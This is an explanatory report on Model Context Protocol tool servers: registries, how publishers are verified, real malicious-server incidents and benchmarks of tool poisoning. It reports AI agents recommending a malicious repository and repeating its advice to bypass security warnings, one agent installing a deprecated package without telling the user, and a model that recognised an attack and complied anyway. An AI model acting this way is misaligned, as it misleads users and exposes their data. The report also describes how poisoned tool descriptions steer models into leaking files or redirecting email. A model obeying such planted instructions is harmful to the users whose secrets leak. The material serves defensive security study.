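# Publishing and verifying tool servers for AI agents under open protocols

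## What a tool server is and what connecting one allows

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools. The programs that offer these tools are called tool servers. Without tools, a language model can only write text, so it can explain how to book a meeting but can't book one. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a model as its hands, carrying out one suggested step after another. With tools, the model can find a free hour and send the invitation. Anyone can write a tool server and publish it. Connecting one gives its author some influence over the model and, often, some access to a computer or an account.

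Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released MCP on 25 November 2024. The main argument for a shared standard was that it would reduce the number of connectors developers had to build. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of ten AI applications and a hundred tools, which could need a thousand separate connectors, one for each pair. With a common protocol, each application and each tool implements it once, for a total of 110 implementations. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google DeepMind confirmed support for it a month later.

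In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block (*Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). The Stack reported that eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, had each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's strategy and budget. These arrangements have no bearing on whether a given server is safe. The standard is open, so a server's author can use it without anyone's permission.

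### One call from start to finish

Every call involves a host, a model and a tool server. The host is the AI application that connects to servers and passes their tools to the model; Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code as examples. The host contains a small component called the client for each connected server, though security papers often call the host itself the "client". The model reads text that the host supplies and writes text that the host acts on, but never contacts the server.

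Suppose a user has connected a weather server. The host sends the server a request with the name `tools/list`, and the server replies with a tool definition for each of its tools. A short definition looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Current conditions for a city",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "city": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["city"]
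  }
}
```

The host adds this definition to those from every other server the user has connected and gives the model the combined list. When the user asks whether to take an umbrella in New York, the model picks `get_weather` from the list and fills in "New York" as the city. The host sends the tool name and city to the server in a second request, `tools/call`. The server runs its code and returns a result, perhaps one line with a temperature and "partly cloudy". The host gives the result to the model, which answers the user or calls another tool.

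The server's author writes text that the model reads before the call (the definition) and after it (the result). The definition can have an effect even if the model never calls the tool, because the model reads it in a list with the definitions of all the other tools. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) makes the general point that anyone who can write into a field the model reads can sway the model's decisions without changing any program logic. The protocol also doesn't ensure that a tool's description matches its code. A tool named `get_weather` may fetch the weather and also copy a file to a stranger, and the host would still see a description that mentions only the weather.

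After the model chooses a tool, the host can pause and ask the user before making the call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that governs this exchange, states that a human should always be able to refuse a call. In specifications of this kind, "should" marks a recommendation, so a host that runs every call without asking can still conform. An obligation, marked by "must", requires hosts to distrust annotations, the optional notes in which a definition describes the tool's behaviour, unless they come from a trusted server. Determining whether a server deserves trust is harder, and the specification's rules for tools do not solve that problem.

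### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the user's own machine. The host starts it as an ordinary program, usually from a downloaded package, and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (`stdio` in configuration files). The server has the same privileges as the host. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires hosts that offer one-click installation to show the full command before running it. It only recommends warning users about privileges and running the server in a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses and secrets a program can reach. Without a sandbox, a weather server that needs only a city name can typically read any file the user can, including private keys.

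A remote server runs on its operator's machine, and the host reaches it at a web address. Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, runs one for its customers. A remote server cannot directly open files on the user's disk, but it receives whatever the model puts into the arguments of a call, which can include much of the user's documents if the model has just read them. It often also holds an access token, a string that a service issues after the user has logged in and agreed, and that lets its holder act on the user's account until it expires. A token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading or deleting files. The broader the scopes, the more a thief can do with a stolen token.

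Users never see the code that a remote server runs. The operator may publish source code, but that alone does not tell users whether the server is running it. The operator can also change the server at any moment. *Why MCP security is different* contrasts this with local packages, where a change has to arrive as an update that someone can inspect first, though few people do. The specification also lets the list of tools depend on the permissions a caller presents, so a reviewer and a customer may legitimately receive different lists from the same address.

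Like a remote server, a local weather server sends the user's request to a machine that the user cannot inspect, because it has to get its forecast from an outside source.

### The places a server passes through

Between the author's keyboard and the user's host there are several stops, and each holds something different.

| Place | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository | The code as its author writes it | GitHub |
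| Package registry | The built package that users download | npm, PyPI, Docker Hub |
| Official registry | A description of the server and a pointer to its package or web address | The MCP project's own public list |
| Aggregator or directory | Descriptions again, sometimes with ratings or a review | Claude's connectors directory |
| Host | The live connection and the user's consent | Claude Desktop |

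The author uploads the package separately from the source code, and the upload alone does not prove that the two match. The official registry holds no code. The Model Context Protocol project intends it for directories to copy from, rather than for hosts to read directly, and leaves security scanning to the package registries and the directories. If a directory copies entries without examining them, a server can reach a host with only the scrutiny it received from a package registry such as npm. A server that exists only at a web address does not go through a package registry, so it does not receive that scrutiny either.

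A file with the name `server.json` holds the registry's description. The one below follows the example in the Model Context Protocol quickstart for publishers, with an invented package and a placeholder for the link:

```json
{
  "name": "io.github.my-username/weather",
  "description": "Forecasts by city",
  "repository": {
    "source": "github",
    "url": "<web address of the source code>"
  },
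  "version": "2.3.0",
  "packages": [
    {
      "identifier": "@my-username/city-forecasts",
      "version": "2.3.0",
      "registryType": "npm",
      "transport": { "type": "stdio" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The part of `name` before the slash is the namespace. Here it points to the GitHub account `my-username`, which the publisher must control. `repository` points to the source code. The first `version` is the version number of this registry entry. `packages` specifies the npm package and version that the user's machine will download. The host will start that package locally and communicate with it over `stdio`. An entry for a remote server has a `remotes` field with a web address and doesn't need a `packages` field. Some entries have both. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, copied the entire official registry in August 2026 and found packages in 73.1% of its version records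 and web addresses in 35.9%.

A server's registry entry does not list its tools, so a person who reads the entry sees none of the text that the model will read. Kraishan looked through 72,606 version records and found no tool definitions, because the format has no place for them. The `description` field is a separate blurb, which the registry limits to 100 characters (Bharti 2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*).

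An entry like this identifies a package by name and version number, but these are only labels, and hashes and digital signatures are more firmly tied to the package's content. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the fingerprint, so two parties can compare fingerprints to check whether they have the same file. A digital signature is a value that someone computes from a file with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this content. Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether the content is harmless. *MCPThreatHive* notes that MCP does not require signatures or fixed versions for the tool definitions that servers provide.

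### How many servers there are

The official registry began as a volunteer effort. Model Context Protocol (2025) dates the effort to February 2025, when the protocol's creators, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, asked two outside teams to help build a central list. The registry opened as a preview in September 2025, and the project's documentation still describes it as one.

The number of servers has grown steeply since the summer of 2026. Bharti's copy of the registry held 18,966 active servers on 28 July 2026. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which its publisher updates monthly, counted 64,935 on 15 November. By 5 December, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* listed 78,140, nearly all of them from the official registry. Larger totals may come from counting every version as a server. The registry returned 257,748 version entries on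 15 November.

Download counts show a similar pattern, with more noise. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the current version of the protocol, reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build servers and hosts. The *Guide* counted about 656 million for the Python and TypeScript kits alone in the 30 days to mid-November. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so these numbers are a poor measure of how many people use MCP.

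Actual use seems far more concentrated than the listings. AgentMarketIndex could measure installs for 24,806 servers, and ten of them accounted for about 65% of all those installs. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star on GitHub, the site's equivalent of a bookmark. Most servers that somebody might ask to have approved will have little or no track record.

Directories vary in what a listing means. Developers submit their servers to Anthropic's connectors directory for Claude, which had just over 950 entries in July 2026, according to *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026). The official registry held about twenty times as many at the time. The independent directory MCP Servers advertises more than 9,800 and includes paid sponsors among its featured entries, so an entry may be featured because someone paid for it.

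### What "verified" can mean

A directory that puts the word "verified" next to a server may have checked any of five things:

1. Who published it?
2. Is the code theirs?
3. What does it do?
4. What can it reach?
5. Has it changed since somebody last looked?

The official registry's checks answer the first question. For packages, they also answer part of the second, because the publisher must put the server's registry name inside the package. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to any of the others.

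When a publisher lists a remote server, the registry confirms that the publisher controls the name. But according to the Model Context Protocol guide to remote servers, nobody checks that the publisher controls the web address, and several names may point to the same address. The account `my-username` can therefore be real even if the server behind its listing belongs to somebody else.

Genuine authors also publish insecure code, so verifying that a package came from its stated author does not make it secure. Kraishan ran a pattern-matching scanner on the source code of 14,353 servers and, after correcting for false alarms, estimated that 6.8% are exposed to the network, for instance because authentication is switched off. Kraishan attributes this mostly to careless defaults.

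How well a server behaves is also separate from how much it can access. Even if a reviewer reads every line of a local weather server and finds nothing unrelated to weather, the program still runs with all of the user's privileges, and an outsider who exploits a flaw in it gets those privileges. A server in a tight sandbox with no access to files can still return a false forecast, or a result that contains instructions to the model.

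The registry does not allow a version's entry to change after its author publishes it, according to the Model Context Protocol project's FAQ. However, the code at the web address in that entry can still change, and a later version can list a different address. Of the 8,900 servers in Kraishan's census with more than one version, 370 had switched to a different host machine while keeping their name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but the registry cannot distinguish a migration from a takeover.

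Reinstalling the same version of a server does not guarantee that its tools will behave the same way. *ProbeID* (2026) reinstalled four servers at the exact versions it had recorded earlier, and three tools responded differently. Only their error messages had changed, because these came from a library whose version nobody had pinned. That change was harmless, but a harmful one could get in the same way. Also, a server that was harmful when released will pass every later check for changes if its author doesn't modify it.

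## How harmful servers have reached users

The first harmful tool server that researchers caught in public use was `postmark-mcp`, a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. It let an AI application send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. The Hacker News dates the upload to 15 September 2025. The developer, who had 31 other packages on npm, had copied the code from Postmark's genuine server on GitHub. According to the security company Koi, the first fifteen versions only sent email. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, had one extra line that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer's own address.

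A user would have had trouble noticing, because the email arrived and the tool reported success. Postmark later said that it had no involvement with the package and had not published its own server on npm before the incident. Anyone who looked there for the official server would have found an impostor and no original to compare it with.

Koi's automated scanner flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed, and its researchers then found the line. Koi published its findings on 25 September (Infosecurity Magazine, *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*), eight days after the harmful version appeared. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed continued to copy emails. OSV's public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), lists 1.0.16 as the first affected version, and ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*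 lists 1.0.18 as malware too, so updating would not have helped.

Koi put the damage at about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but these figures are guesses. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use, that each of those was a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News counted 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, and one person or automated system can account for many downloads. Koi also warned that a tool like this can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, though this one was legitimate for only two days if the upload date is right. Its fifteen clean versions were little evidence that it was safe, because a developer can publish that many in an afternoon.

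### A cloned health-data server

The next attack took much more preparation. Tomek Korbak, an engineer at OpenAI, published a server that lets a model query sleep and fitness data from the Oura ring. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (5 February 2026) describes how attackers copied it. SmartLoader is a malware operation that researchers first noticed in early 2024, when it mostly targeted people looking for pirated software.

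According to Straiker, a clean copy of Korbak's project appeared on GitHub around November 2025, and four more accounts copied that copy. About a month later, a new account published the harmful version and listed the earlier accounts as contributors, but left out Korbak. The attackers then submitted it to public directories, including MCP Market, where it appeared beside genuine servers.

The source code on GitHub matched the original, but the release archive, which users download to install the program, contained an additional file. When run, that file installed StealC, which collects saved passwords, login sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to reach other machines. Reading all the source code on GitHub before installing the archive would not have prevented the infection.

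Straiker ran the hidden program, extracted text from its memory and matched it to SmartLoader's known methods, which is good evidence for who made the malware. Its case against the individual GitHub accounts is weaker because it rests on recent creation dates, similar activity and the missing credit to Korbak, and Straiker alone makes the accusation. Straiker, which sells protection against such servers, also wrote that the clone exposed thousands of developers, but it gave no count of downloads or victims.

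### FakeGit and the agents that recommended it

Five months later the same malware turned up on a much larger scale. Island, a company that makes a browser for businesses, published *AgentBaiting* on 20 July 2026. *AgentBaiting* describes FakeGit, a campaign of about 7,600 harmful GitHub repositories under some 6,600 profiles. More than 800 of the repositories posed as MCP servers or as skills, which are packaged instructions that teach an agent a task. The creation of AI-themed repositories peaked in April 2026, when the attackers made nearly 300.

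The attackers copied real projects and published them under believable names. One account name differed by a single character from an established developer's. Another repository advertised a server for Databricks, a data platform, with 263 tools. Its download button led to a ZIP file containing a small launcher, a renamed program for running scripts, and a script disguised as a text file, but no server. Island found this structure throughout the campaign, though file names varied. Users who followed the instructions ran the malware directly, so the attack could succeed before any host connected to anything.

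Public directories helped spread the repositories. Island found more than 600 listings on sites including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market, but could not tell whether the attackers had submitted them or the directories had collected them automatically. Some listings reproduced the attackers' installation instructions, including the download link.

Island also counted more than 14 million downloads, but that total is a poor measure of how many MCP users were reached because it covers about 200 repositories across the whole campaign. The three most-downloaded examples Island names are a web-page parser, a résumé parser and an image generator.

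AI agents could also find these repositories on a user's behalf. Island's researchers asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find a free skill for writing cinematic prompts and explain how to install it, without giving it a link. Claude searched the web, followed results through an MCP marketplace to GitHub, and opened one genuine repository and one from the campaign. It recommended the genuine one but offered the other as an alternative and repeated that repository's instructions, including advice to click past any security warning. In other runs Claude inspected the harmful repository more closely, recognised the suspicious contents and refused to recommend it.

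Island also asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free Walmart server, again without giving a link. Gemini's first recommendation was a repository from the campaign. ChatGPT listed three options and recommended starting with the same repository. Island reported no success rate for any of the three products, so the test shows that agents can pass on such instructions but not how often they do. Both requests were also for something free from no particular publisher, which probably made an unknown account more likely to come up.

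An agent can also pick a bad server without an attacker's help. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reported on session transcripts that the security firm Glow Labs had reviewed. When asked to set up a server for GitHub, one agent chose an abandoned example server from Anthropic over the one that GitHub maintains. Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of them, the server's name seems to have come from the model's training data, and in the rest, the user had asked for that server.

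In one session the agent looked the package up on npm, got a deprecation notice, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Four of the flaws in these old servers are severe. One lets an attacker run any command on the machine by planting text that the model treats as an instruction. Nobody has seen attackers use the flaws so far, and the maintainers do not plan to fix them.

### Servers that act at launch

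In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro reported two fake servers that ran malicious code before the model called any tool. The attackers presented them as helpers for Lighter and Aster, two cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points towards token giveaways. The servers supposedly let users ask an agent about a wallet's trading volume and eligibility. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), one of them began a hidden task as soon as Apiiro launched it on an isolated Windows machine, and was downloading an encrypted program about 18 seconds later. On a later start this took about 7 seconds.

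One part of the malware stole passwords and wallets. Another watched the clipboard and replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' 23 addresses. Hosts that ask the user before each tool call gave no protection, because there was no tool call to approve. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had described this possibility a year earlier, explaining that a local server's start-up code runs on the user's machine before the user or the model uses the server.

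Users found the servers through GitHub's search. Apiiro tried 54 searches that a developer might make, and in 18 of them a repository from this operation came first. The attackers raised the rankings with fake activity. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to come from an account farm, and a bot had made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded code changes. The attackers published nothing on npm or its Python counterpart PyPI, so the scanners that monitor those registries had nothing to examine.

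ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) dates Apiiro's report to 26 November. GitHub had removed 17 of the operation's repositories by then, but the attackers were still adding new ones two days later. The 23 wallet addresses had received about $49,900 since February. That sum may differ from what victims lost, and the share that came through the two servers is unknown because the operation also ran fake trading bots and wallet tools. Apiiro did not say how many victims there were.

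### Attacks that work through the model

In all four cases, ordinary code did the damage, and the attackers did not need to manipulate the model once that code was running. In tool poisoning, by contrast, the attacker hides instructions to the model inside a tool definition, and the model carries out the harmful steps itself.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated the attack on 1 April, five months before `postmark-mcp`. The researchers wrote a server with a tool for adding two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read two private files first and pass their contents in an extra input field. When the user asked for a sum, the model read the files through Cursor's own file access and called the tool with their contents in that field. The server thus received the user's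 secret key and the settings file for the other connected servers, which often contains passwords.

Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed a simplified summary and hid most of what the model was about to send, so the call looked like arithmetic. Blocking the server's access to the user's disk would not have helped, because the model fetched the files for it.

In a second experiment, the attack worked without the harmful tool running. Invariant Labs connected two servers, a trusted one that could send email and a harmful one that again offered addition. The addition tool's description falsely stated that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send every message to a certain address. When the user asked for an email to a named person, the model used the trusted tool but sent the message to the attacker. This works because the model cannot reliably tell from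 the combined list which server may give instructions about which tool. The log would have shown calls only to the trusted server.

Invariant Labs also described the rug pull, in which a server shows the user a harmless tool definition for approval and later replaces it with a poisoned one.

A tool's definition can mislead a model without giving it instructions. Zhao and colleagues describe a restaurant-booking tool whose input fields ask for health details, supposedly to prevent allergic reactions, and a helpful model may fill them in. A tool's results can also contain instructions. In another of their examples, a memo tool saves the user's note correctly and then returns a request to email the note to an outside address, which a reviewer who reads only definitions would miss.

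### Lookalike names

Names can deceive people, models and software, each at a different point. On npm, a name may begin with a scope, a prefix that belongs to one organisation, as in `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github`, the official example server for GitHub. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), a record in a public malware database, identified an impostor named `mcp-server-github`, which has no prefix. Installing it sent the attacker the machine's name and the folder the user was working in, even if the user never started the server. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a similar impostor for the database program Postgres.

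A model chooses servers by name as well. Zhao and colleagues describe a host connected to two servers, PayPal's `paypal-mcp-server` and an attacker's `official-paypal-server`. The word "official" may lead the model to prefer the attacker's server.

Two servers may also offer tools with exactly the same name, and the result depends on the software that assembles the tool list. Pydantic AI, a library for building agents, rejects the duplicate. Other libraries fail or silently drop one of the definitions.

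### How often poisoned definitions work

*When the Manual Lies* (2026) ran 32 poisoned test cases five times each on eight models that are now old. Attempts to make GPT-4o run commands succeeded 98% of the time, and attempts to make it insert harmful code always succeeded. The rates for Claude 4 Sonnet were 96% and 98%. The models also completed the user's own request nearly every time, so a victim would have had little reason to investigate.

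*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarizes an older benchmark, MCPTox, which included 1,348 harmful cases built around 45 real servers and found that more capable models were often easier to exploit. A plausible reason is that a model that follows instructions well also follows an attacker's instructions well.

The newest large test, Shaikh and Montaruli's *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), does not fit that pattern. In July 2026, the researchers tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios. They ran each model in 12 set-ups, eleven using frameworks (libraries for building agents) and one using a direct connection. Every agent had access to an honest server that could read files and make web requests, a harmful server with poisoned definitions, and a folder with a planted secret. The user's request was always innocent. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the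 agent made a call that served the attacker, such as reading the planted file or addressing data to the attacker's machine, or if that machine received a request.

Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, but the models differed enormously:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
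| Llama 4 Scout | 28.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted the attacks far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think that the effort each company puts into safety training explains most of the variation. They acknowledge that some models may also have done well because they had been trained on similar attacks, since the scenarios came from published techniques. An attacker who invents new wording for a particular model could succeed more often than these figures suggest.

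The choice of framework mattered much less. Nine of the twelve set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the twelve contained a deliberate defence against poisoned definitions. Pydantic AI's rate was lower, at 16.6%, because it does not load duplicate names, which happened to block some of the scenarios.

The attacks counted as successful varied widely in severity. The planted secret demonstrably reached the attacker's machine in 255 cases, or about 3% of all the attacks that produced a result. That figure probably understates the real danger. In about half of the successful attacks, the model sent its data to a tool on the harmful server, where the experiment only recorded the call but a real attacker would have kept the data.

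A model can also recognise an attack and still comply with it. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those cases it correctly described the text as an attack and then followed its instructions.

Subtler manipulation may still work on models that resist hidden orders. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied a related system in which web pages offer tools to an agent. It measured how often a manipulated description led GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a harmful tool. The rate ranged from zero to 78%, depending on the model and the tactic. Attacks on weaknesses in the protocol itself succeeded at least 82% of the time, and better models offered little protection against them.

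Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organisations that maintain the software between server and model, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes the most widely used framework in the test, said its library is supposed to pass definitions on unchanged. Microsoft and the German company deepset said users should connect only servers they trust. Each answer is defensible for the software concerned, but together they leave the decision to whoever approves the server.

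### What failed in each case

The four real cases differ in which kinds of check could have stopped them.

| Case | Publisher identity | Code integrity | Behaviour | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `postmark-mcp` | A stranger used Postmark's name | Package differed from Postmark's own code | Copied emails | Harmful from version 1.0.16 |
| Oura clone | A new account copied Korbak's project | Archive held a file missing from the original | Stole passwords and wallets | None reported |
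| FakeGit | Copied projects, lookalike accounts | Databricks download held no server | Stole passwords and sessions | None reported |
| Lighter and Aster servers | Strangers posed as helpers for the exchanges | No mismatch: the launch code was in the repository | Ran malware at launch | Malware arrived by download at each test start |

A review of `postmark-mcp` on its first day would have found nothing wrong, but pinning version 1.0.15 would have kept the harmful line out. Pinning would not have protected users of the Oura clone, because the archive was harmful from the moment they could download it. They needed someone to compare the archive with the source code. For the Lighter and Aster servers, that comparison would have found no difference, and only reading or running the code could have exposed them. Someone reading the code would have seen only the part that fetches the malware, and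 the attackers could replace the malware without changing the repository.

Poisoned definitions can pass the first two checks, since a server's real author can write one and release it in an intact package. The abandoned servers in Glow Labs' transcripts had a genuine publisher and unaltered code, so they pass too. They were dangerous because nobody was maintaining their code any more.

Publisher identity failed in all four real cases, but a check that requires only proof of account control would not have stopped the attackers, because they controlled the accounts they published from. Postmark advises using a package in its name only if Postmark's own documentation lists it. That check would have stopped `postmark-mcp` on the first day. It is less useful for a server like the Oura one, whose genuine version came from an engineer at OpenAI rather than the company that makes the ring.

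## Who may publish, and how registries check who is publishing

The official registry lists a server for anyone who can prove they control the name it is listed under. Several AI companies run their own directories with different requirements. OpenAI verifies the publisher's identity, Anthropic scans the server, and GitHub chooses servers by hand.

### What the official registry accepts and removes

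The Model Context Protocol project accepts open-source and closed-source servers, provided they are publicly accessible. A package must be in a public package registry, and a remote server must accept connections from outside a private network. The terms of service (Model Context Protocol, 2025) also require publishers to be at least 18, to give accurate details about themselves, and not to falsely suggest that another company endorses their server. Entries go live without human review, so these requirements mostly matter after someone complains.

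Under the Model Context Protocol moderation policy, the registry's maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. Illegal content includes hacking tools, and malware is removed whatever its author intended. Spam includes a server submitted under several names and a server that returns only advertising. The maintainers do not remove servers for having bugs, duplicating other servers or having security vulnerabilities, so a listing may stay up after a security team finds a vulnerability in the server.

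The policy tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", because the registry is a community project with little capacity to moderate. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that anyone who finds a malicious server should report it both to the package registry that holds the code and to the official registry, by opening an issue on GitHub. If the server exists only at a web address, there is no package registry to report it to.

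### Anthropic's directory

Anthropic reviews servers before admitting them to its curated directory. By default, the review is an automatic scan for breaches of policy. Anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit a remote server, except on Team and Enterprise plans, where an account owner has to do it. Anthropic no longer accepts local servers on their own, so authors have to put them inside a plugin, a package that can also hold skills. The author fills in a form with a company name, a support contact and a privacy policy, confirms having run every tool, and agrees to seven policy statements. A server that passes the scan normally appears with the label "Community".

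Some listings later receive a "Verified" label and a checkmark. For these, reviewers test whether each tool works. Authors cannot apply for the label. Anthropic automatically selects candidates from servers that look highly useful to Claude's users, so the servers that people review most closely are not necessarily the risky ones. Anthropic states that verification is not a security audit and that a developer can change the tools afterwards. The label does not change what the tools can access once a user has connected the server.

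The written policy is much stricter than the scan. Anthropic forbids hidden or encoded instructions, tool descriptions that do not match what the tool does, and attempts to push Claude towards other tools the user did not request. Servers may not move money or use AI to generate images, video or audio unless Anthropic has agreed in writing. Developers must also verify that they own or control every domain their software connects to, but Anthropic does not ask them to prove it with a DNS record or a file on the domain, so this rule seems to rely largely on the developer's word. The submission form also has an option for servers built on a third party's service that the developer does not control, which appears to conflict with the rule.

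These rules determine which servers people find, but have little effect on which ones they can connect. A Claude user can paste in the web address of an unlisted server and use it with the label "Custom", which means that Anthropic has not reviewed it. Listing a server gives it more exposure, because every server in the directory is eligible for Claude to suggest during a conversation, while custom servers are never suggested. Community servers that have passed only the automatic scan are apparently eligible too. On Team and Enterprise plans, Claude suggests only servers that the organisation has already added, so the organisation's own choice is the more important filter there.

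### OpenAI's directory

OpenAI distributes tool servers inside plugins, through a directory that ChatGPT shares with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, authors must first verify their identity, either as an individual or as a business, and OpenAI rejects any plugin that appears under an unverified name. The directory takes the developer's name from the verified identity, so a stranger cannot simply enter "Postmark" as the developer, although this rule does not cover the plugin's title.

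OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* next describes two checks on the server. One is an automatic scan of its tools, and the other requires the author to place a token on the server's domain. The official registry does not make this second check, which covers the server's address. For the review, the author supplies a test account, a video of the plugin working, five requests it should carry out and three it should not. In OpenAI's example, a plugin that searches and summarises notes should not act on a request to delete them all.

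A rejected author can appeal by replying to the decision email. OpenAI reserves the right to remove a plugin at any time, without notice. Its requirements also exclude some honest publishers. For example, a project that keeps its data in the European Union cannot currently submit a plugin with a tool server.

Approval for OpenAI's directory brings less exposure than approval for Anthropic's. OpenAI chooses which plugins appear on its directory's main pages and says that few will appear there when they are first published. Users can find the rest by searching for the name or following a direct link. This should make users less likely to come across an unknown server by accident, but it does not help someone who searches for the wrong name.

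Both companies are more careful with servers that have a different web address for each customer, because a reviewer who tests one address has not tested the others. OpenAI allows such servers only from developers it already knows and trusts, and Anthropic publishes their listings only after they have received the Verified label.

### GitHub's hand-picked list

GitHub's registry is much smaller. GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* counted 44 servers, and the *MCP Registry* page showed 64 on 13 January 2026. The guide asked authors to publish in the official registry first, then email GitHub's partnerships team to request a place.

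GitHub had planned to open the list. In November 2025, someone replying for GitHub told Wolfe-Jam, a developer who wanted a listing, that copying from the official registry would begin within days. By 18 May 2026, Wolfe-Jam had published six servers in the official registry but found none of them on GitHub's list, where the developer counted about 97 servers. Someone later replied that GitHub could now copy new versions automatically, but only for servers that its staff had already added by hand. That person could not give the criteria for adding a server.

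A server's place on GitHub's list means that a person at GitHub decided to include it, but it is hard to say what else it means. GitHub suggests that users look at a server's stars and at whether it comes from a verified organisation. Verification is the better signal because attackers can fake stars, as those behind the Lighter and Aster servers did.

### Registries that a company runs for itself

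The official registry excludes servers that only a narrow group can reach, such as a company's internal servers. The project recommends a private registry for these. The project publishes a specification that other registries can follow, so that hosts can read them all the same way, but it does not support companies that want to run their own copy of its software.

A private registry can also hold outside servers that the company has vetted, and then it becomes an allow list. GitHub's version works in four steps:

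1. The company sets up a registry that follows the specification.
2. Its administrators add the servers they have approved.
3. They enter the registry's address in GitHub's enterprise settings.
4. When a developer tries to install a server in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, the editor consults the list and refuses anything absent from it.

In practice, the fourth step has been weaker than this. GitHub warns in its enforcement documentation that the check compares only a server's name or ID, and that a developer can get around it by editing configuration files. For the highest security, GitHub advises companies to switch off MCP servers in Copilot, its coding assistant, until stricter enforcement is available. This allow list helps prevent mistakes, such as an employee installing the first search result, but it should not be the only barrier against someone determined to install a forbidden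 server, or against malware that can edit the same files.

Docker's *MCP access policies* describes one rule for registering a server and another for using it. The registration rule can match attributes other than the server's name, such as the address that identifies it. This rule applies only to future registrations, so a company that introduces a ban still has to deal with servers that its developers registered earlier.

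On Claude's business plans, an owner must add a server for the whole organisation before members can connect to it with their own accounts.

| List | Who may apply | Check before listing | Who does the checking | Servers listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official registry | Adults with a GitHub account or a domain, for servers the public can reach | Control of the name, form of the entry, and a matching name inside any package | Software; maintainers may remove entries later | About 78,000 (December 2026) |
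| Anthropic's directory | Anyone on a paid Claude plan; owners on business plans | Policy scan; for the Verified label, a test of each tool | Software; reviewers for some servers | Just over 950 (July 2026) |
| OpenAI's directory | Verified individuals and businesses | Identity, control of the server's domain, tool scan, test cases | Software and a review team | Not stated in the submission rules |
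| GitHub's registry | Authors already in the official registry, by email | Criteria not public | GitHub staff | About 97 (May 2026) |
| Company registry | Whoever the company allows | Whatever the company requires | The company's administrators | Varies |

By AgentMarketIndex's count, the official registry has roughly 800 times as many servers as GitHub's list, so most servers somebody wants to connect will have passed only the checks in the first row.

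### Four ways to prove a name

Publishers can prove their identity to the official registry in four ways, and the method they choose determines which names they can use. All four methods use `mcp-publisher`, a small command-line program that the publisher runs.

| Proof | What the publisher does | Names it allows |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub login | Enters a one-time code on GitHub's site | `io.github.alice/...` |
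| GitHub Actions identity | Publishes from an automated job in a repository | `io.github.alice/...` or an organisation's name |
| DNS record | Adds a line of text to the domain's public settings | `com.example/...` and names for its subdomains |
| File on the domain | Puts a small file on the website | `com.example/...` |

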